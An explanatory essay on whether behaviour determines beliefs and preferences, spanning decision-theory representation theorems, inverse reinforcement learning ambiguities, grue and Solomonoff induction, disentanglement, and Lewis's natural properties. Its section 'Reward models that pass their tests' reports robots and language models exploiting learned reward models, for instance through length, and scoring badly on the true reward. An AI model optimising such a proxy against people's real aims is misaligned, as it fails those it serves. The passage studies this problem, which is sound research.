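Schwarz traces the conflict with Lewis to how the theorist decides which acts and outcomes count as the same. If outcomes are whole worlds, two different acts can never have the same outcome, because the resulting worlds have different histories. A theorist who treats a prize won in a bet and the same prize received as a gift as one outcome is assuming that Karl doesn't care how he got it. Schwarz adds that a modest assumption of this kind, that the value of a result generally doesn't depend on the choices that led to it, might be enough for bets to reveal beliefs after all. That may be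 right for money prizes, but an observer who makes this assumption will misread Erna, the dinner guest who won't take the last piece of fruit, because she cares how she gets an apple.

Elliott thinks the disagreement over acts is secondary, because others have proved similar theorems with weaker assumptions about acts, and somebody who distinguishes only two or three outcomes may really have all the acts that Savage needs. The main problem, in Elliott's view, is that the theorems start from a complete ranking of acts, which choices do not supply. If Karl ranks four options in the order a, b, c, d, he chooses a, and nobody learns how he ranks c and d. To find out from the choices he would make under other evidence, we would need evidence that tells him only that he will do c or d, and no stream of sights and sounds has exactly that content.

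Economists would ask instead what Karl would choose if c and d were his only options. Elliott replies that Karl would first have to learn that they were. People normally have many more options than the ones they are considering. Someone deciding between a Thai and an Italian restaurant could also sing a Springsteen ballad. If the only options left were those Karl now ranks 83rd and 84th, his situation would be very strange, and he would need very different beliefs to recognise it. His choice there would therefore be poor evidence of what he believes and wants now. This argument is convincing for menus that remove nearly everything, but Elliott allows that a small change to a menu may leave a person's beliefs nearly as they were. For example, customers who find that a shop has run out of apples do not change their beliefs about how the world works.

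The two explanations are compatible, but Schwarz's is more directly relevant to the choice of features, because fixing the outcomes in advance also decides which of their properties can matter to Karl. Schwarz warns that his reconstruction uses Jeffrey's formula and does not carry over directly to causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. Elliott reports that Williams obtained the same kind of result for Lewis's causal theory in 2016.

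### A trilemma for interpreters

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a person, Karla, and wants to deduce her beliefs and desires. They argue that every existing theorem for doing this has at least one of three defects: it leaves her beliefs underdetermined, applies only if she has preferences that no real person has, or requires information that the physical facts do not contain.

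In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences don't fully determine their beliefs. People rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true, and this ranking constrains only the products of probability and utility. An interpreter can therefore assign a higher probability to something a person dislikes, and a weaker dislike of it, without changing the ranking.

| Weather | Probability if she mildly dislikes rain | Utility | Probability if she dreads rain | Utility |
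|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| cloud | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| rain | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −3 |

Both interpretations rank every proposition about the weather in the same order. The news that it will not rain has a utility of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, if Karla mildly dislikes rain and 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, if she dreads it. Either way, it ranks between the news of sun and the news of cloud. But she thinks cloud is likelier than sun if she mildly dislikes rain, and less likely than sun if she dreads it. This ambiguity disappears if her utilities have no upper limit, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's utilities are unlimited in this way.

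Savage's stronger axioms also remove the ambiguity, but they require preferences over impossible acts. Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that a version of the theorem needs only two constant acts, which are acts that have the same consequence in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that, even then, some act would have to lead to the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Savage's theory also requires inaccessible information. The modeller constructs the states, acts and consequences, and the physical facts don't show whether Karla divides up her situation in the same way.

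James Joyce's solution adds a ranking of propositions by Karla's confidence in them, but that ranking is part of what the interpreter wanted to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals will reveal which conditional she prefers.

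Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not claim to have ruled out every possible theorem. They also assume that there is a fact about whether Karla thinks sun or cloud is more likely. Someone who thinks beliefs are only patterns in choice can accept the two weather interpretations and deny that either is the correct one.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids these questions about belief by assuming that the person knows how actions lead from state to state. Even then, behaviour does not determine the reward, as Ng and Russell acknowledged from the start. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy does equally well and is therefore optimal.

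Rewards that are not zero can be ambiguous too. Let γ be the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called *potential shaping*. The person receives a bonus on entering a state and loses the same amount, after discounting, on leaving it. The changes along any path therefore add up to −Φ of the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

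For example, someone at an orchard gate can stay there, for a reward of 0, or walk to the trees and pick an apple, which ends the day. Let Φ be 10 at the trees and 0 elsewhere, and let the discount rate be 0.9.

| | Reward for walking | Reward for picking | Total at a discount rate of 0.9 | Total at a discount rate of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.12 |
| Shaped reward | 8 | −9 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

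With a discount rate of 0.9, the person stays at the gate under either reward, but someone with the original reward slightly dislikes the walk and slightly likes picking apples, while someone with the shaped reward loves the walk and hates the picking. With a discount rate of 0.88, the person with the shaped reward sets off for the trees and the person with the original reward still stays at the gate. With a larger Φ, an even smaller change in the discount rate is enough to make their behaviour differ. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a reward function learned at one discount rate can be as wrong as possible at another, however close the two rates are.

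Reward can also move between the possible results of a single action. If a lottery ticket wins half the time, its average reward is 5 whether a win is worth 10 and a loss is worth 0, or both are worth 5. As in Lewis's manoeuvre, value moves between cases that the person cannot choose between, and the average stays the same. Changing the environment again reveals the difference. If the odds of winning improve, only a person who values winning more than losing has a new reason to buy a ticket.

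How much remains ambiguous depends on how the observer thinks people choose. A common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, taking each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>βQ</sup>, where Q is the total reward they can expect after the action and β measures how reliably they choose. Skalse and Abate prove that under this model, with a known β, shaping and moving reward between results are the only ambiguities. More is ambiguous if the person never errs. A perfect chooser who always takes the apple from a bowl of apples, pears and plums doesn't reveal whether they prefer pears or plums, whereas a Boltzmann-rational chooser who prefers pears to plums will take pears more often. Errors are therefore informative if the observer knows what kind they are.

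### Dividing a policy into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that proviso. They write p(R) for the policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R, and they call a pair (p, R) compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. They first prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π, since p can be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of a person's policy therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the few planners that cannot produce that policy from any reward function.

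Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity favours a seemingly contrived planner that ignores its reward, rather than excluding it as one would hope. They give three compatible planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about someone who always buys sweet fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | They want nothing and buy sweet fruit anyway |
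| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do, and always succeed |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They want to avoid exactly what they do, and always fail |

Reversing signs also gives the same policy outside these extreme cases. For any planner p, define −p by −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible with the policy too. If (p, R) describes a buyer who wants sweet fruit and makes a few mistakes, then (−p, −R) describes a buyer who makes the same choices but hates sweet fruit and nearly always chooses wrongly.

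Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity to compare the simplicity of these pairs. This measure depends on the programming language, so they restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for a compatible pair into a program for π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the pair in the middle row of the table, these instructions assign 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and attach a routine that looks for the largest number. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, including the reversal of signs, adds more than c bits.

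Converting the simplest compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so all three are within c bits of the minimum complexity. By the same reasoning, reversing any pair changes its complexity by at most c bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c has to be, but under a prior of 2<sup>−K</sup> even a ten-bit difference makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another. The theorem shows that a person's wants and their exact opposites differ little in complexity and that either may be simpler, but not that they are equally probable. Choices between imports could correct a bad prior in the fruit shop, but here both pairs produce the same policy, so no choice shifts the odds between them.

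Armstrong and Mindermann prove all this, given a reasonable language, but they only conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. By the correct pair they mean the one that matches human judgements about when people are being rational. They argue for the conjecture informally, because they think that formally defining such a pair would probably solve the whole problem. Their argument starts from how detailed human biases are. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to specify the exact size of every such effect.

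The policy already contains the behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that dividing it into wants and errors takes further information. They point to disagreement between people. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nobody has found a simple rule for making the division, despite a very long search. If the correct division is by definition the one that matches human judgement, these disagreements suggest that specifying it takes many arbitrary choices. Someone who thinks one division is correct regardless of human judgement could reply that a simple rule exists and people apply it badly.

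Much of the result would hold even if the conjecture were false. The correct pair would then be among the simplest, but so would the degenerate pairs and the reversal of the correct pair.

Suppose that a helper has to act for the person without knowing which reward function is correct. The *regret* of a policy is the expected total reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy in question. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy π that the helper follows,

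max<sub>R</sub> Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max<sub>π′, R</sub> Reg(π′, R).

Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. To see why, call the largest possible regret D and suppose that it occurs under the reward function R. The values of the best and worst policies under R then differ by D, and the value of the helper's policy lies between them. The helper's regret under R is the gap between its policy and the best one, and its regret under −R is the gap between its policy and the worst one, because reversing the signs makes the worst policy the best. The two gaps add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

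A helper who knows that the buyer cares about sweetness, but not whether the buyer likes or dislikes it, can do no better in the worst case than to buy sweet and unsweet fruit equally often. A helper with good reason to think the reversed reward improbable can expect to do much better, though according to Armstrong and Mindermann that reason has to be a normative assumption.

### Models of error that are slightly wrong

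In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope that it is roughly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far small errors in the assumed planner can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one ranking reverses the other.

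An observer who estimates a policy from a sample of choices will get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that, with such an error, no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a distance of less than 1 if any reward function is possible. (A model is continuous if small changes in the reward make only small changes in the policy.) For example, consider two Boltzmann-rational buyers with β = 1. One values sweet fruit 0.01 more than unsweet fruit, and the other values it 0.01 less, so they take the sweet fruit 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. A tiny error is enough for the observer to mistake one buyer for the other, although they rank the fruit in opposite orders. The example also suggests some caution about the theorem, because the distance ignores how strong a preference is. It counts confusing these two buyers as the worst possible mistake, even though neither would much mind getting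 the wrong fruit.

Errors about the discount rate cause a different problem. Suppose the person at the orchard gate discounts at 0.9 and has the shaped reward, so they stay where they are. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.88 looks for a reward function that makes staying the best choice at that rate. The person's real reward function doesn't, so the observer is certain to infer a different one. Skalse and Abate prove that with any mistake about the discount rate, however small, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 of the real one, and they call that distance very large. The same holds for any mistake about how actions change the state. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so observers can expect to make mistakes about the rate.

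Mistakes about β, by contrast, do not matter, because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who only needs to know which policies are best. If this observer assumes Boltzmann-rationality, the answer will be right for anyone who takes every action at least some of the time and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their errors. An observer who assumes that the person never errs cannot tolerate these errors. Random slips are therefore a much smaller problem than a bias that makes a worse action the most frequent, as when a smoker who would rather quit keeps smoking.

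These theorems are about what an observer can guarantee, and typical cases may be better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The results on discounting and on the effects of actions also assume that the true reward function could be any function at all. Skalse and Abate note that considering a narrower class might avoid these results, if the observer could be sure that the class contained the true reward function. But an observer who considers only rewards that depend on sweetness and origin, for example, has narrowed the class by choosing features.

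None of the theorems about rewards establishes where such features should come from. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen, and both they and Skalse and Abate take the list of states and actions as given. In the fruit shop, the whole policy would include the choice between imports, so the observer could see whether the buyer takes the fruit with s or the fruit with t, but would still have to decide whether the buyer wanted it. An observer who had seen only choices among local fruit could not predict the choice between imports, even knowing that the buyer never errs. Real observers face both problems. They have to choose features first, because they must extend a partial record to new cases before they have a whole policy to divide into desires and errors.

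## The view that enough data and simplicity can supply the features

A shopkeeper who has served someone for a year usually knows what they like without ever having chosen a feature basis. The most hopeful view explains this by general principles of learning that are the same for every subject. On this view, those principles will rule out gerrymandered rival hypotheses such as "wants t" once the record of behaviour is long and varied enough.

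### Random sampling

Neth argues in *Random Emeralds* that someone about to examine ten emeralds in random order has a reason to give "all emeralds are grue" a low prior. If this person learned only that five of the emeralds are green and five are blue, they would have no reason to expect one order of colours over another, so each of the 252 possible orders should get the same probability. If T falls after the fifth emerald, "all grue" describes only the order in which all the green stones come first, so its prior can't exceed 1/252. With the same T, the limit falls to 1/15,504 for twenty emeralds and 1/2,118,760 for fifty. "All green" has no such limit, because ten green emeralds can come in only one order of colours.

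Neth derives the equal treatment of orders from two premises. The first is that sampling is random, so the emeralds are equally likely to turn up in any order. The second is that green is *observation-independent*, meaning that learning which emeralds are green gives no information about when they will turn up.

Neth argues that grue is not observation-independent, so a speaker of "grue" can't turn the argument around and put a limit on "all green". Take two emeralds, a and b, which are both blue with probability 0.6 and both green with probability 0.4, and let T fall between the two observations. If we learn that a is grue, it is either green and observed first or blue and observed second. The probability that a comes second rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because blue is more likely than green. If we learn instead that a is green, the probability stays at 0.5. The test compares probabilities, so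 it doesn't matter which colour words a speaker treats as basic.

Goodman could accept the arithmetic and ask where the 0.6 and the 0.4 came from. Someone else might think that the emeralds are both grue with probability 0.6 and both bleen with probability 0.4. For this person, learning that a is grue does not change the probability that it comes first, while learning that a is green raises that probability to 0.6. The argument then favours grue. Neth grants that the axioms of probability allow such priors. He answers that this person believes in an inexplicable link between a stone's colour and when somebody picks it up, which is almost like believing in magic, and that merely speaking the language of grue commits nobody to this belief.

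This is an advance on the bare puzzle because it separates the choice of words from the judgements that affect predictions. But predictions now depend on judgements of independence instead of the choice of features, and Neth leaves open what grounds these judgements. If people learned them from experience, all of that experience came before T.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how often predictions succeed. They simulated drawing 100 things at random from 10,000, a million times for each frequency of a property G in the population. The sample frequency differed from the population frequency by less than 0.04 on average, even in the worst case, when half the population had G. They then tested a grue-like property, G\*, which a thing has if it is in the sample and has G, or is outside the sample and lacks G.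 When everything has G, the whole sample has G\* but only 1% of the population does, an error of 0.99.

The simulation selected the things with G independently of the sample. Thorn and Schurz point out that selecting the things with G\* independently would have reversed the result. They argue that this reversal cannot happen with real emeralds because greenness is *intrinsic*, meaning that it depends on the stone itself and not on its relations to other things. They think anyone who takes grue to be the intrinsic property is making a factual mistake, and that common sense and science are good enough evidence of this. They say they are not answering the sceptic who doubts all induction.

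Their approach allows predictions with very gerrymandered properties, and they find that natural properties are more reliable mainly when the sample is small. The fruit shop example suggests why a large random sample can do without natural properties. A large random sample of everything the person buys will almost certainly include imports, so the observer can see whether the person takes the fruit with s or the fruit with t. If one choice in ten involves imports, a random record of ten choices has a 35% chance of missing them all, but for a record of a hundred the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

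However, observers of preferences can seldom sample like this. In the example, all ten choices came from a shop that sold only local fruit. Nobody can sample next year's choices either. This hardly matters for emeralds, since we have good reason to think that their colours do not depend on the date, but tastes change. Observers also often want to know what someone would choose in a situation that has never arisen.

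### Complexity and measurement

Simplicity is supposed to help where the record runs out, but it seemed to depend on the choice of language. Scorzato thinks that tying complexity to measurement removes most of this dependence. He counts two formulations of a theory as equivalent only if the translation between them preserves its logic and also preserves what scientists can measure and how precisely. The *epistemic complexity* of a model M is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation:

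C(M) = min<sub>M′ ≡ M</sub> length[P(M′)],

where P(M′) stands for the assumptions of M′, including assumptions about what is directly measurable. Kolmogorov complexity needs a fixed language, whereas this definition takes the minimum over all languages. Without the condition on measurement, the minimum would be trivial, because somebody could always write the whole theory as Ξ = 0.

Scorzato requires a single direct measurement to give a central value inside one convex region of error, meaning a region without gaps or dents. A thermometer reading, for example, can't be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". Grue violates this condition near T. If an observer records an emerald's colour and the time on a slightly inaccurate clock, the result is one small region on a chart of colour against time. On a chart of grue and bleen, the same region splits in two, because the stone is grue if the observation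 came just before T and bleen if it came just after. Grue also causes a problem long after T, because nobody can tell which green emeralds in a drawer are grue if nobody recorded when they were first examined. Scientists can still measure grue with a colorimeter and a clock, but only indirectly, so a theory that uses it needs an extra step.

The July 2025 version of Scorzato's paper applies this to a satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. If "Ξ-people" means everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, the theory needs only the short assumption that Ξ-people seldom lie. But to use this word throughout science, researchers would have to ask the participants in every study whether they had lived in Bielefeld. They haven't, so the reformulated theory is less accurate than the ordinary one and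 not equivalent to it.

The proposal seems to favour s, which customers can taste, over t, for which they need the label. But this depends on the customer's instruments. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent, Tamara, whose sensor combines colour and date and outputs only whether things are grue. A warehouse scanner could likewise output only t, and anyone who relied on it would need the label to work out whether a fruit was sweet. Scorzato himself calls the boundary between direct and derived measurement "largely conventional" and allows it to differ between theories, within his conditions.

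He claims only to describe which theories scientists keep, and he invites critics to find a counterexample in settled science. Even if they never find one, the rule may be a poor guide to what people want, because people often care about properties that take several steps to measure, such as price per kilo. A preference for local strawberries and imported lemons could well fit t better than s.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

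In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction that gives each computable hypothesis a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose each event has two possible outcomes and the learner always predicts the one whose hypotheses have more of the remaining weight. Each mistake then refutes hypotheses that hold at least half of that weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true hypothesis's 2<sup>−K</sup>, so the learner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence. (When the outcomes involve chance, Solomonoff proved a similar limit: the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most K ln 2 / 2.) By the invariance theorem, a change of language raises the limit on mistakes by at most a constant.

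This works well for the observer whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", with T at the start of day 21. On day 21 he predicts a blue emerald and sees a green one. This refutes "all grue" and every other hypothesis he has left except "grue until day 21, and bleen from day 21 on", which is his way of saying "always green". He gave that hypothesis a weight of 2<sup>−22</sup>, so under the general limit he could have made up to 22 mistakes, but he makes only one. From day 22 he always agrees with the observer who started from "green". Someone who had set T at day 1,000 would also make only one mistake.

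The guarantee requires that the true hypothesis be computable and that the learner see each outcome after predicting it. No program can compute K for every hypothesis, so real learners can only approximate the method. The theorem also limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how serious they are. A supermarket buyer might predict customers' choices among local fruit perfectly for years, then make a first mistake by ordering a thousand crates of the wrong import. Someone who could predict every choice would still have Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of dividing the choices into wants and errors.

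### The same person in many environments

An observer who can vary the circumstances learns more from each choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity in an inferred reward function into representational and experimental parts. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the difference is representational, only a matter of units. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere either. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the environments used so far do not distinguish between the rival rewards.

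Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove all the experimental ambiguity if they can put the agent in any environment with the same states and actions. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. For example, if a person's favourite fruit has a value of 1 and their least favourite has a value of 0, an observer can offer them a choice between a pear and a lottery with an even chance of the other two. If the person takes the pear, its value is at least 1/2, and the next lottery can offer the favourite with a probability of 3/4. Ten such choices locate the value of the pear to within 1/1,024, and an environment with many states can include many such choices at once. When observers can choose only from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that a greedy rule, which always picks the most informative one next, does nearly as well as possible.

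This work changed researchers' goal for inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), earlier methods aimed to mimic good behaviour in the environments they were given, whereas observing many tasks is meant to allow generalisation to new ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward function, up to an added constant, if the agent's choices are partly random in a known way and the environments differ suitably in their discount rates or in how actions change the state. In the orchard gate example, a slightly lower discount rate was enough to separate the two reward functions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that one person can take the place of two if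 the environment changes and the person adapts.

All of these results assume that the person has the same reward function in every environment, and whether that holds depends on the choice of features. If "apple" is a single state, the reward of Erna, the polite dinner guest, seems to change when there is also an orange in the basket. If the last apple and an apple beside an orange are different states, her reward can stay the same, but her behaviour in one environment no longer shows what she wants in the other. To apply what they learn in one environment to another, the observer has to decide which differences between the two don't matter to Erna.

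The results also assume that the person chooses optimally or errs in a known way. If a person's errors make them choose the opposite of what they want in every environment, observing them in more environments will not reveal this. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that real people do not follow its idealised model.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who copies this learner's last choice will do almost as well as the learner, but may learn only which option is best. Someone who watches only thrillers might prefer them to everything else, or might like all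 genres equally.

The other kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational with respect to reward estimates that improve over time. The observer can again infer the rest of the ranking from the learner's errors. Suppose β is 1 and a viewer's choices settle at 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries. The observer can infer that thrillers are worth ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25, more than comedies, and comedies ln 2, or about 0.69, more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer's own estimates improve quickly enough and the viewer keeps choosing every option reasonably often.

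The observer has to know β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the model does not capture the limits of human reasoning. The model also starts from a list of options. If the options are genres but the viewer follows a favourite composer across genres, the observer will get accurate values for the genres and still predict badly when the composer moves to documentaries.

### More kinds than cases

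Offering some imported fruit settles the fruit example because there are only four kinds of fruit. Thirty yes/no features give 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, kinds of option. A person making one choice a second would need 34 years to try each kind once.

Once somebody has chosen the features, assuming simplicity can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a learner sees randomly chosen options, each labelled as liked or disliked, and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. By a standard result in learning theory, (ln N + ln 20)/0.1 examples give the learner at least a 95% chance of being right about at least 90% of new cases from the same source, if the truth is among the N hypotheses considered. If the person's likes depend on at most two of the 30 features, there are fewer than 7,000 hypotheses, so 119 examples are enough. If the person could like any set of kinds,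 the same formula gives more than seven billion examples, which is more than the number of kinds. The reduction comes from assuming that at most two features matter, but a preference that depends on two features in one set may depend on all 30 in another.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Second-Order Induction*, study whether a learner can discover from the data which features matter, using a model of how people learn what makes cases similar. A child may compare cars by colour, but adults have learned that the make is a better guide to quality. In the simplest version of the model, the learner selects some yes/no variables and treats two cases as similar if they agree on all of them. To score a selection, the learner removes each past case in turn, predicts its outcome from the average outcome of the remaining similar cases, averages the squared errors, and adds a small penalty for each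 variable used.

One of their examples has twelve cases, which could be twelve occasions on which somebody was offered a fruit:

| Fruit offered | Times taken | Times refused |
|---|---|---|
| sweet, local | 1 | 1 |
| not sweet, imported | 1 | 1 |
| not sweet, local | 0 | 4 |
| sweet, imported | 4 | 0 |

Judging similarity by either sweetness alone or origin alone gives an average squared error of 0.2. Using neither variable gives 0.30, and using both is worst, at 0.33, because some of the groups are then too small to predict from. The two best selections lead to different predictions about whether the person will take the next sweet local fruit. An observer who uses sweetness gives a probability of 5/6, and one who uses origin gives 1/6.

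Argenziano and Gilboa prove that such ties disappear if the number of variables is fixed, each variable is informative, the outcome depends only on these variables, and the number of independent cases keeps growing. If the complexity penalty is small enough, the learner will then almost certainly use all the variables. This supports the hopeful view. Someone who uses both s and i sorts fruit into the same four groups as someone who uses both t and i, so the two make the same predictions. With enough cases in every group, the choice between these two bases no longer matters.

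The opposite happens if the number of cases is fixed and people keep thinking of new variables. The probability that two selections with no variable in common will tie for the best score then approaches 1. With twelve outcomes, for example, a yes/no variable generated by coin tosses has a 1 in 2,048 chance of matching all twelve or reversing all twelve, so about five out of 10,000 such variables will seem to be perfect predictors. Argenziano and Gilboa also prove that finding the best selection is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance of the problem in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows.

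They contrast car theft, where insurers have many similar cases and a limited number of relevant variables, with revolutions, where there are few cases and endless variables. Preferences differ in the same way. An observer could learn what bread someone likes from a few months of purchases. Predicting whether the same person would want to emigrate is more like predicting a revolution, since most people face that choice once or never.

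### Features from unlabelled data

A learner can find its features in data other than people's choices. It could first study millions of pictures of fruit, look for properties that vary independently of one another, and use those properties to describe what people want. Researchers call this *disentanglement*, and in the late 2010s many of them hoped to do it without labels.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that independence alone is not enough to identify the features. If the sweetness and size of fruit vary independently, each along a bell curve with the same spread, then sweetness plus size and sweetness minus size also vary independently along bell curves. The data fit both descriptions equally well. They proved that, for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously,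 there are infinitely many ways to mix all the factors together without changing the distribution of the data.

Yes/no features are sometimes easier to tell apart. If half of all fruit is sweet and half is imported, independently, then t is also independent of i, and the basis {t, i} looks as good as {s, i}. But if 70% of both local and imported fruit is sweet, then 70% of local fruit has t and only 30% of imported fruit does, so a search for independent features would reject {t, i}. The theorem shows that a learner can't rely on such clues when the factors are continuous.

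Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. A model's random starting point and tuning often mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

Later work has shown what information or assumptions to add. In 2020, Locatello and other colleagues used pairs of pictures in which only some of the factors differ, without telling the learner which ones. In the same year, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the factors, up to some simple transformations, if it also observes a variable, such as the time or a class label, that shifts their distribution in enough different ways. Others have since used experiments that change one factor at a time, or restricted how the factors can produce the data.

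These results weaken the pessimistic reading of the 2019 theorem, because a learner can get some of this extra information without anyone naming the features. For example, it can distinguish s from t using pairs of pictures that differ in few respects. If a grower plants the same variety abroad and the fruit stays sweet, only i changes in the basis {s, i}, while both features change in {t, i}. But this works only if sweetness and origin tend to change one at a time, and the learner has to assume that they do.

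### Reward models that pass their tests

Engineers now often train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour, by asking people which of two examples they prefer. They can check the model on comparisons held out of the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied how far this check can be trusted by training reward models for simulated robots on tasks where they knew the true reward. Some models predicted the held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but robots trained to maximise the learned reward scored badly on the true reward.

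The models had learned features that correlated with the true reward in the training examples but were not part of it. Irrelevant features in the input, errors in the stated preferences, and missing information about the robot's situation all made this worse. The held-out comparisons could not reveal the problem because they came from the same source as the training data. Training then worsened the problem by taking the robots into situations unlike those in the data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

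Researchers soon found the same pattern in language models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported that much of the improvement from training on human preferences came with longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of it. A year later, *RRM*, by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, added training comparisons between replies written for different prompts. A reward model can't get these right by relying on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length. The method reduces the problem, but it assumes in advance which features are irrelevant.

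Someone who thinks data are enough can reply that the engineers stopped collecting data too soon. If the engineers ask people about the situations a newly trained robot gets into, each failure supplies the comparisons that were missing, and after enough rounds the robot should stop being rewarded for the wrong features. This is a practical version of Solomonoff's limit on mistakes. It is a good policy when mistakes do little harm and people can recognise them, but the robot has to make each mistake before anyone can correct it.

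## The view that the world marks out the right properties

A robot that knew beforehand which features mattered would not have to learn this from its mistakes. Metaphysical realists think there is a fact about which features deserve attention, because only some properties mark real similarities between things. David Lewis had argued that behaviour alone never settles what someone believes and wants, and he based his solution to that problem on this realist idea.

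### Natural properties and eligible contents

Lewis called the properties that mark real similarities *natural*. For example, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Properties*). On this view, green would still be more natural than grue if our interests had been very different, or if intelligent life had never existed. Green therefore can't owe its status to how people have used the word, contrary to what Goodman thought.

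Lewis called the most natural properties *perfectly natural*. He thought that a list of which things have which perfectly natural properties would describe the world completely, and he looked to physics to find out what these properties are. Other properties are more natural if they can be defined more briefly in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

Lewis then used naturalness to choose between interpretations. A belief or desire has an *eligible* content if the properties it involves are not too unnatural. The correct interpretation of a person best balances fitting their behaviour with ascribing reasonable attitudes, and having eligible contents is part of what makes attitudes reasonable. When several interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, eligibility can decide between them.

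In the fruit example, Lewis would define both s (sweet) and t (exactly one of sweet and imported) in terms of physics, not in terms of each other. A fruit is sweet if it contains enough of certain sugars, while "imported" involves national borders and would take far longer to define. The shortest definition of t presumably includes both definitions, so "wants s" is more eligible than "wants t". Having a single word for t does not shorten its definition in terms of physics.

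The emerald case needs one more step in the argument, because blue is as natural as green. Suppose Karl has seen many emeralds, all green. If he expects the buried ones to be blue, he has in effect concluded that emeralds are grue, which is a less natural property than green. An interpreter who follows Lewis will therefore take him to expect green ones.

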